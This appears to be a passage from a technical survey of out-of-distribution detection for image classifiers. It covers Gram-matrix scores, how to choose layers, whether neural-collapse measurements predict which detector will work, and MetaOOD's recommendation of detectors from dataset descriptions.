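Suppose a layer has two channels and three positions. On one image, the channels are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1), so the diagonal Gram entries, the sums of squares, are 5 and 10, and the entry for the pair is 2. On another image, the channels are (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 3). The diagonal entries are again 5 and 10, but the pair's entry is 7 because both channels respond in the same places. If that entry ranged from 1 to 4 for the predicted class in training, the first image has no deviation and the second has a deviation of (7 − 4)/4, or 0.75, which comes only from the combination of channels.

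Correlations may matter less than the example suggests. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) replaced the Gram matrix with the maximum of each channel and got slightly better results on average. Most of GRAM's performance probably comes from comparing each layer with its own class-specific ranges.

Sastry and Oore tested GRAM on ResNets and DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. GRAM beat the other detectors in 15 of 24 combinations, even though Lee's ensemble was tuned on OOD images. When Sastry and Oore used one block of the network at a time, the early blocks were much more informative than the late ones.

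Many of those tests used versions of LSUN (scene photographs) and TinyImageNet that Zhang and colleagues later left out of OpenOOD v1.5 because the images contain artefacts that make detection trivial. Early layers are well suited to detecting such artefacts, so the tests probably overstate both GRAM's performance and the value of early layers. Sastry and Oore themselves reported that GRAM does badly on near-OOD images, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network.

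### Why GRAM looks poor in one benchmark and strong in another

GRAM ranks second, behind SCALE, in the 56-recipe comparison. That is hard to reconcile with its ImageNet-1k results in OpenOOD v1.5, where it scores below the softmax baseline on both near-OOD (61.70%) and far-OOD (79.71%) sets.

Part of the conflict concerns the code. Krumpl and colleagues took their GRAM, which follows the official implementation, from Humblot-Renaux's modified copy of OpenOOD. This implies that the GRAM in OpenOOD v1.5 differs from the official one. Zhang and colleagues describe the v1.5 version as reading intermediate layers too, so that can't be the whole difference.

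*A noisy elephant in the room* gives some further evidence. In its best-case results, GRAM is one of five detectors that exceed 90% AUROC on at least one training set with wrong labels. In OpenOOD v1.5, GRAM stays below 80% on every benchmark, even with clean labels. However, the layer-ensemble Mahalanobis score is also among the five, so much of the gap may come from the networks and test sets, or from reporting best cases.

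The test images differ as well. Krumpl and colleagues found GRAM notably robust on the digits, clothing and synthetic images they added to the OpenOOD sets, and linked this to its use of early layers. They also found that GRAM's scores hardly depend on whether the network classifies an ID image correctly, so difficult ID images are no more likely than others to look OOD. The 61.70% figure, by contrast, covers only near-OOD images, on which Sastry and Oore had already found GRAM weak.

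So a detector can rank high over varied test sets and still do poorly on near-OOD images, and even a faithful implementation of GRAM could be mediocre on them. Measuring how much the code matters would require running both versions of GRAM on the same network and test sets.

### Choosing layers without OOD images

One simple rule based on the tunnel is to read the last layer of the extractor, which Masarczyk and colleagues recommend when the data may shift. Finding that layer takes ID labels and a new probe for every layer, and the usual criterion can still pick the wrong one. In one of Harun and colleagues' VGGs, the ID probe reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, but transfer accuracy had been falling since layer 9.

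Another approach is to combine layers and let unlabelled ID images choose the combination. Meza De la Jara and colleagues do this for CLIP:

1. Score a set of ID images at every layer.
2. For each candidate group of layers, which always includes the last, average each image's scores.
3. Sort the averages into the $B$ bins of a histogram, with a share $p_b$ of the images in bin $b$, and compute the entropy

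$$H = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

4. Keep the group with the lowest entropy, the one whose ID scores are most concentrated.

The entropy is 0 if all the ID images fall into one bin and 1.39 if they spread evenly over four. Concentrated ID scores allow a tighter threshold, which should let fewer OOD images through.

With ImageNet-1k as the ID data, combining middle layers with the last layer lowered the average FPR95 of a CLIP ViT-B/16 from 42.27% to 30.70%. FPR95 fell from 57.34% to 25.51% on Textures but rose from 37.41% to 45.58% on SUN. AUROC on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset, rose from 73.53% to 80.98%, so middle layers can also help with images that resemble the ID data when they supplement the last layer instead of replacing it. Average FPR95 barely changed on the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 (37.16% to 37.09%), and supervised ViTs gained very little from combining layers.

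Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good detector. If a layer gave every image the same score, averaging it with the last layer would halve the spread of the scores, which can lower the entropy, but the images would still rank in the same order. In the paper's own comparison, random groups of layers performed about as well on average as the groups chosen by entropy. But the random groups' results varied widely, and the entropy rule helped by avoiding the groups that performed badly.

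The extra computation is small. Choosing the group takes about 50 seconds on one graphics card, and reading the extra layers of the ViT-B/16 raised memory use from 0.57 to 0.63 gigabytes and the time per image from 218 to 225 milliseconds. However, the best groups differ between ID datasets, so the group has to be chosen again for each new classification task.

GRAM uses every layer, which takes a lot of storage. The last stage of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so storing the smallest and largest values of every Gram entry for 1,000 classes and ten powers would take about 42 billion numbers for a single layer. Sastry and Oore found that replacing the entries with row sums changes the results by less than half a point, and it reduces the total to about 41 million.

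Another way to choose a block is to compare feature lengths. This method makes stand-ins for OOD images by cutting ID photographs into tiles and shuffling the tiles. It then picks the block with the highest ratio of average feature length on the originals to average feature length on the shuffled copies. If these averages are 12 and 10 in one block and 9 and 5 in another, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.8, so the method picks the second block. The feature length in that block then serves as the OOD score.

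Choosing the block that best separates ID images from images with shuffled tiles requires no real OOD data, but the choice depends on the kind of distortion used. Shuffling destroys shapes and keeps colours and textures, so it favours a block that responds to shape. That block may still miss an unfamiliar animal, because the animal's shape is coherent and the penultimate features of many NINCO photographs have larger norms than those of ID images.

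## Can the degree of neural collapse predict which detector will work?

Someone with a new classifier usually has no OOD images like the ones it will receive, so they can't test every detector and keep the best. It would help if they could predict which detectors suit the network from a few numbers computed on ID data alone. Janiak and colleagues found one such number for Mahalanobis scores on transformers, the product of intrinsic dimension and spectral slope. Measures of neural collapse might work for more detectors, because many scores depend on tight classes, evenly spaced class means, or weights that line up with those means.

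Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this idea on 376 classifiers: 280 VGG-13s trained from scratch, 40 vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights, and 56 ResNet-18s held out for testing predictions. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (200 classes of small images) and SuperCIFAR-100, which groups the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad classes.

The convolutional networks also differ in training method. ConfidNet trains with the ordinary classification loss, then trains a second head to predict the probability of the true class. The DeVries method mixes the true label into the prediction when the network's estimated confidence is low, and penalises low confidence. Deep Gamblers adds an "abstain" option to the classes.

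### Groups of tied winners

The study compares 22 detectors, half computed from the logits or probabilities and half from the features. It measures error with the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve). To compute this, the study accepts the inputs one by one from the highest score down, records at each step the share of all inputs that are accepted mistakes, and averages these shares. Only OOD inputs count as mistakes, because the study leaves out ID images that the network misclassifies.

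Suppose a detector ranks two ID and two OOD inputs in the order ID, OOD, ID, OOD. Accepting the first one, two, three and then all four lets through 0, 1, 1 and 2 OOD inputs. These are 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the four inputs, so the average is 25%. Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking would give 18.75%. The study multiplies these values by 1,000, so they become 250 and 187.5.

Many of the 22 detectors are nearly tied, so naming a single winner would be misleading. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank the detectors on each test and look for groups in which no two detectors differ significantly. If A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A beats C, then A and B form one group and B and C form another. The top group contains the detector with the best average rank and those tied with it.

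They also sort the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID dataset in CLIP's feature space. The house-number dataset, for example, is mid for the CIFAR datasets and far for TinyImageNet.

On the VGG-13s, the top groups for near-OOD data most often include the energy score, the maximum logit and NNGuide, which multiplies a base score such as the energy by a measure of similarity to the nearest training examples. On mid and far data, CTM and fDBD lead. Both compare a feature's direction or position with the classifier weights. The best detectors are different on the fine-tuned transformers, where a reconstruction score leads on mid data for three of the four ID datasets, and the residual score and ViM are among the leaders on far data.

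### Eight measurements of collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe each network by eight numbers, computed from its training data and classifier weights. All eight would be zero under complete neural collapse.

| Property | What the number measures | Computed for |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths | Standard deviation of the lengths, divided by their average | Class means; weights |
| Equal angles | Standard deviation of the cosines between pairs of classes | Class means; weights |
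| Widest spacing | Average distance of those cosines from $-1/(C-1)$ | Class means; weights |
| Tight classes | Papyan's ratio of within-class to between-class variability, divided by $C$ once more | Features |
| Self-duality | Mismatch between class means and weights | Both together |

The last number is the most important one for comparing the VGGs with the transformers. Put the weights in a matrix $W$ with one row per class, and the centred class means in a matrix $M$ with one column per class. Scale both so that their squared entries add up to 1, and add up the squared differences between them:

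$$\left\lVert \frac{W^\top}{\lVert W\rVert_F} - \frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(WM)}{\lVert W\rVert_F\,\lVert M\rVert_F}$$

The subscript $F$ marks the square root of the sum of squared entries. The fraction on the right is a cosine, so the gap is 0 when weights and class means line up perfectly and 2 when they are orthogonal. In the earlier two-class example, the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so weights of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give a gap of 0. Weights of (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), which corrected the atypical image in the memorisation example, give a cosine of 0.89 and a gap of 0.21.

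The table gives the self-duality gap and the within-class ratio for both kinds of network.

| ID dataset | Self-duality gap, VGG-13 | Self-duality gap, transformer | Within-class ratio, VGG-13 | Within-class ratio, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 1.09 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.002 | 0.037 |

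The VGG-13s are strongly collapsed by both measures. The transformers are weakly collapsed, mainly because their classifier weights aren't aligned with their class means. On the three CIFAR datasets, the transformers' classes are only about one and a half times as loose as the VGGs', but their self-duality gap is 7 to 40 times as large.

### Why strong collapse suits some scores and weak collapse others

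CTM, as used here, is the largest cosine between a feature vector and any class weight vector. If the network is self-dual and its classes are tight, almost every ID feature points along its class weight and scores close to 1. An OOD feature that points between the weights, or in a direction where the weights have no component, scores much lower.

The other score, fDBD, comes from Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*. For each class $c$ other than the predicted class $\hat y$, it estimates how far the feature would have to move before the head preferred $c$. It then averages these distances and divides by the feature's distance from the mean of the training features:

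$$S_{\text{fDBD}}(x) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat y}\frac{\left|(w_{\hat y}-w_c)\cdot h + b_{\hat y}-b_c\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat y}-w_c\rVert\;\lVert h-\mu_G\rVert}$$

In the two-class example with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the boundary is the vertical axis. The ID input at (2, 1) and the OOD input at (2, 3) are both 2 away from it. Their distances from the overall mean are 2.24 and 3.61, so dividing boundary distance by distance from the mean gives scores of 0.89 and 0.55. Liu and Qin introduced the division because boundary distances grow with distance from the mean for both ID and OOD inputs. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, fDBD had an average FPR95 of 31.09%, against 32.24% for ViM and 44.88% for the energy score. fDBD has no settings to tune.

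Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier find that CTM works best on the VGGs trained on TinyImageNet, which have the lowest within-class ratio, and that fDBD works best on those trained on CIFAR-100, which are the least self-dual. They argue that when class means and weights diverge, distance to the decision boundary is better for detection than closeness to a class prototype.

That explanation is incomplete, because their version of CTM also uses the weights rather than the class means. If the weights are equally long and evenly spaced and there are no biases, the sum in fDBD simplifies to $C$ times the predicted class's logit. The two scores then differ only in the denominator, which is the feature's length in CTM and its distance from the training mean in fDBD. So fDBD's advantage on CIFAR-100 may come partly from centring the features.

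The transformers learned features during pretraining that keep variation the new head doesn't use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give the example of a network pretrained on dogs, foxes, wolves and coyotes, then fine-tuned on a dataset where the only similar class is "dog". The new "dog" region may cover all four animals, so a score based on the weights would accept a wolf.

Reconstruction scores instead rebuild the feature from the main directions of ID variation and measure the error, much like the residual score. Kernel PCA, the version that does best here, first applies a nonlinear transformation, so it can also fit ID data that lie along a curved surface. A wolf's feature may contain parts that dog images never produce, which would increase the error. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier treat these explanations as exploratory.

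### Do networks with similar profiles rank detectors alike?

The contrast between VGGs and transformers mixes collapse with architecture and pretraining. A stricter test compares networks of the same kind. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did this separately for the transformers and for the VGGs from each of the three training methods:

1. Standardise each of the eight measurements, so that they all have the same spread, and compute the distance between the profiles of every pair of networks.
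2. Rank the detectors on each network. For every pair of networks, compute 1 minus the rank correlation of the two rankings. This is 0 for identical rankings and 2 for reversed ones. For four detectors, swapping the last two gives 0.2.
3. Correlate the two sets of distances.
4. Shuffle the networks 9,999 times and repeat step 3, to see how large the correlation gets by chance.

The correlation was 0.63 for ConfidNet, 0.62 for DeVries, 0.37 for Deep Gamblers and 0.70 for the transformers, all far above chance. Detectors therefore tend to rank similarly on networks with similar collapse profiles.

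Some of this correlation could arise because both quantities depend on how well the network learned its task. After controlling for performance on ID data, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.59. After controlling for the ID dataset, the correlation fell to between 0.31 and 0.41 in three groups and disappeared for Deep Gamblers. Among the transformers, no significant correlation remained after controlling for ID performance, dataset and learning rate together (0.09).

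In three of the four groups, the most informative measurement was how close the classifier weights come to the widest possible spacing, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77. Computing it requires no images. But it may partly be a proxy for the number of classes, since on the transformers it falls steadily from 0.29 with ten classes to 0.04 with 200.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also compared VGGs that differed in only one respect. When only the training method changed, changes in the collapse profile correlated with changes in the top group of detectors, at 0.61 for networks without dropout and 0.49 for networks with it. There was no such link when only the dropout setting changed. The training recipe is therefore a plausible common cause of both, but the comparison can't show that collapse itself changes the ranking.

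### Predicting a shortlist

The more practical question is whether the eight numbers are enough to choose detectors for a new network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted one logistic regression per detector on the VGG-13s:

$$p_m = \sigma(\beta_m\cdot\phi + \beta_{m,0})$$

Here $\phi$ holds the eight standardised measurements, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $p_m$ is the predicted probability that detector $m$ belongs to the top group. Every detector with $p_m \geq 0.5$ goes on the shortlist. They then applied the fitted models, unchanged, to the 56 ResNet-18s. Each network gets a single shortlist for near, mid and far data, since its user wouldn't know which kind to expect. Fitting the models requires OOD data, but only for the VGGs.

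The fitted coefficients agree with the earlier pattern, in that a larger self-duality gap lowers CTM's predicted probability and raises fDBD's. But for some detectors, the models learned almost nothing. NNGuide's probability stays within 0.031 of 0.5 on every ResNet-18, yet it still appears in 64% of the shortlists.

A shortlist's score is its regret, the error of its best member minus the error of the best detector overall. Suppose detectors A, B, C and D have errors of 176, 178, 190 and 214. A shortlist of B and C has a regret of 2, because B is its best member. A shortlist of A and D has a regret of 0, even though D is the worst detector. Always using C has a regret of 14.

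The table shows the average regret for the ResNet-18s and three other collections. The "best single detector" column uses one detector for every network in the row, chosen with hindsight. The last column shows the expected regret of a random shortlist of the same size.

| Networks | OOD data | Predicted shortlist | Best single detector | Random shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Near | 0.93 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
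| ResNet-18 | Mid | 0.88 | 3.56 | 1.38 |
| ResNet-18 | Far | 0.50 | 2.57 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tuned transformers | Near | 1.44 | 5.85 | 1.30 |
| Fine-tuned transformers | Mid | 4.04 | 3.67 | 3.22 |
| Fine-tuned transformers | Far | 3.43 | 5.90 | 1.03 |
| DINOv2 and CLIP with linear heads | Near | 4.32 | 6.03 | 1.84 |
| DINOv2 and CLIP with linear heads | Mid | 1.63 | 2.07 | 2.63 |
| DINOv2 and CLIP with linear heads | Far | 8.08 | 0.85 | 1.28 |
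| 47 ImageNet models | Near | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1.26 |
| 47 ImageNet models | Far | 1.07 | 3.34 | 1.25 |

On the ResNet-18s, the shortlists cut regret by 55% on near data, 75% on mid data and 80% on far data, compared with always using CTM. But these shortlists hold about eight of the 22 detectors, and regret is measured only for the best of them, which the user has no way to identify. The random shortlist is a fairer comparison, and the shortlists cut regret relative to it by 36% on near and mid data and 65% on far data.

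All of that advantage comes from choosing among the feature-based detectors, where the predicted shortlists have regrets of 0.87 to 1.76, compared with 5.32 to 8.59 for random shortlists. Among the logit-based detectors, the predicted shortlists are no better than random ones.

### Where the prediction fails

On the fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists have lower regret than the predicted ones in every row. The logistic models were trained on VGGs, where reconstruction and residual scores seldom win, so the shortlists include fDBD for 72% of the transformers and ViM for only 28%.

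Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier add to the problem by standardising their measurements within each architecture. A transformer's profile therefore shows only whether it is more or less collapsed than other transformers. This removes the large difference in self-duality between VGGs and transformers, even though that difference coincided with a change in which detectors worked best. A user with a single network also needs others of the same architecture to compare it with.

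Training the logistic models on transformers didn't help. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted them on three of the four ID datasets and tested them on the fourth, the average regret rose from 3.01 to 12.03, slightly worse than that of random shortlists of the same size. Most of this came from SuperCIFAR-100, where the shortlists were often empty and were scored as the worst available detector. There are only 40 transformers, so the test may have been too small to find a real effect.

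The 47 ImageNet models include 16 ResNet-50 recipes, transformers and ConvNeXts. For these models, the predicted shortlists contained the best detector more often than random ones would, in 57% of cases against an expected 37%. But a typical case had two detectors within one point of the best, so a random set of eight rarely missed by much. Average regret over all eight OOD datasets was 1.05 for the predicted shortlists and 1.25 for random ones, which was not a significant difference.

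The results varied by family. On near-OOD data, the predicted shortlists for the ResNet-50s had a regret of 0.30, against 1.03 for random ones. These networks share an architecture and differ mainly in training recipe, much as the VGGs do, so collapse may predict the effects of recipe better than those of architecture. On the ConvNeXts, the predicted shortlists had a higher regret (1.44) than random shortlists (0.89) or always using the Mahalanobis score on unit-length features (0.91).

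All eight measurements describe ID data and the head, not where OOD inputs fall in feature space. In the same study, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed the directions of least variation from the VGGs' features without retraining the networks. Most of the collapse measurements barely changed, though the within-class ratio rose on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The Mahalanobis score still improved in 50 of 64 comparisons, by 24 points on average.

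The 22 detectors also don't include activation shaping. In a separate test on the convolutional networks, ReAct raised the average error for every score it was combined with, while ASH-S usually changed it by less than 0.2 points. The study therefore can't show what degree of collapse suits activation shaping.

### Training a network to collapse more

The evidence so far is correlational. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), Harun and colleagues manipulated the degree of collapse directly. They trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, encouraging collapse in one part of each network and discouraging it in the other.

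The first part, the encoder, has an extra loss that keeps its features spread out. With $\bar z_n$ the unit-length feature of image $n$ in a batch of $N$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\log\min_{i\neq n}\lVert\bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert$$

The penalty grows without limit as two features in a batch come together, so the classes can't shrink to points. The projector sits between the encoder and the head and has two layers, whose weights are frozen in the evenly spaced arrangement of neural collapse. Its output is scaled to unit length.

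The table gives results for an ordinary network and for the two parts of the modified one, averaged over eight OOD datasets. Transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on the features to recognise the OOD classes. For all three measures, a lower number means more collapse or better performance.

| Network | Part | Within-class ratio | FPR95, energy score | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
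| VGG-17 | Ordinary | 0.77 | 94.92 | 49.54 |
| VGG-17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 87.62 | 41.85 |
| VGG-17 | Projector | 0.39 | 65.10 | 66.36 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 1.11 | 97.40 | 49.42 |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 86.17 | 47.72 |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 69.70 | 63.08 |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary | 2.47 | 90.17 | 52.68 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 90.89 | 52.63 |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 83.16 | 63.53 |

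Inside each modified network, the more collapsed part is better at detection and worse at transfer. In a VGG-17, freezing the projector also lowered the ratio from 0.50 to 0.39 and the FPR95 from 74.00% to 65.10%.

The pattern does not hold between networks. The ordinary VGG-17 and ResNet-18 are more collapsed than the encoders but worse at detection. The ViT-Tiny projector is slightly less collapsed than the ordinary ViT-Tiny but better at detection. A VGG-17 with a one-layer projector was marginally more collapsed than the two-layer version, with a ratio of 0.38, but its FPR95 was 87.37%.

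The choice of detector may explain some of this. Harun and colleagues used only the energy score, and their recipe includes label smoothing, which made that score less effective in Xiong's experiments. On the ordinary networks, the energy score accepts 90% to 97% of OOD images, about as many as a random score would. So part of the improvement may come from restoring useful logits, and a distance score might have ranked the networks differently.

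### When forced compactness hurts

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found the opposite when it tested CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each training feature and the centre of its class. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, CenterLoss raised classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%.

The detector measures Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features from a middle block and a late block of the network. A small extra network then combines this distance with a cosine similarity and the entropy of the prediction. This second network was trained on 5,000 photographs of house numbers, and other photographs from the same collection form one of the three OOD test sets. The difference is only 1.2 points, and it reflects the whole system, which has seen OOD data.

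Still, the two findings are compatible. The energy score depends only on the logits, so it loses nothing when a network discards information that its head doesn't use, whereas the Mahalanobis score uses that information. CenterLoss penalises spread in every direction, including those the head doesn't use, so in the two-class example it tends to make the network drop the vertical coordinate. The energy score then stays the same, but the Mahalanobis score can no longer detect the unfamiliar input.

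Classes can also become more compact without becoming more collapsed. The explanation in *Don't Collapse Your Features* is that overly tight clusters compress the margins between classes. If training shrank the spread within each class of the two-class example by a quarter but moved the class means from (±2, 0) to (±1, 0), the classes would be tighter, yet the within-class ratio would rise from 0.06 to 0.14. The frozen projector, by contrast, is meant to space the classes evenly as well as tighten them.

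The ordinary networks in the 2025 experiment also started close to chance, while the CIFAR-10 network was already good at detection. More collapse may help a poor detector and harm a good one, which would fit the slight decline that Haas and colleagues saw when collapse went too far.

Testing these explanations would require training otherwise identical networks to several degrees of collapse and ranking all the detector families on each. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier name this as the experiment that could show whether collapse causes the rankings to change.

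### Choosing a detector from descriptions

*MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) chooses a detector without measuring the classifier. A language model turns short descriptions of each dataset, such as its kinds of object and image size, and of how each detector works into vectors. A regression model trained on past benchmark results predicts each detector's performance from these vectors, and the method recommends the detector with the highest predicted AUROC.

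They tested this on 24 new pairs of ID and OOD datasets with 11 detectors to choose from. The recommended detectors had a better average rank than those from 11 other selection methods, including random choice, averaging all the detectors' scores, and always using the detector with the best past average. They also gave the descriptions to GPT-4o mini and asked it to choose a detector. It picked OpenMax every time and ranked among the top three selection methods, so few methods did better here than using one good detector everywhere.

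MetaOOD requires a description of the expected OOD data, which a user may not have, while the collapse profile requires the trained network and its training data. Qin and colleagues note that MetaOOD may work less well when past benchmarks contain nothing similar to the new task. Because the descriptions don't cover the network, MetaOOD would recommend the same detector for Müller and Hein's two ResNet-50s, which need different ones.
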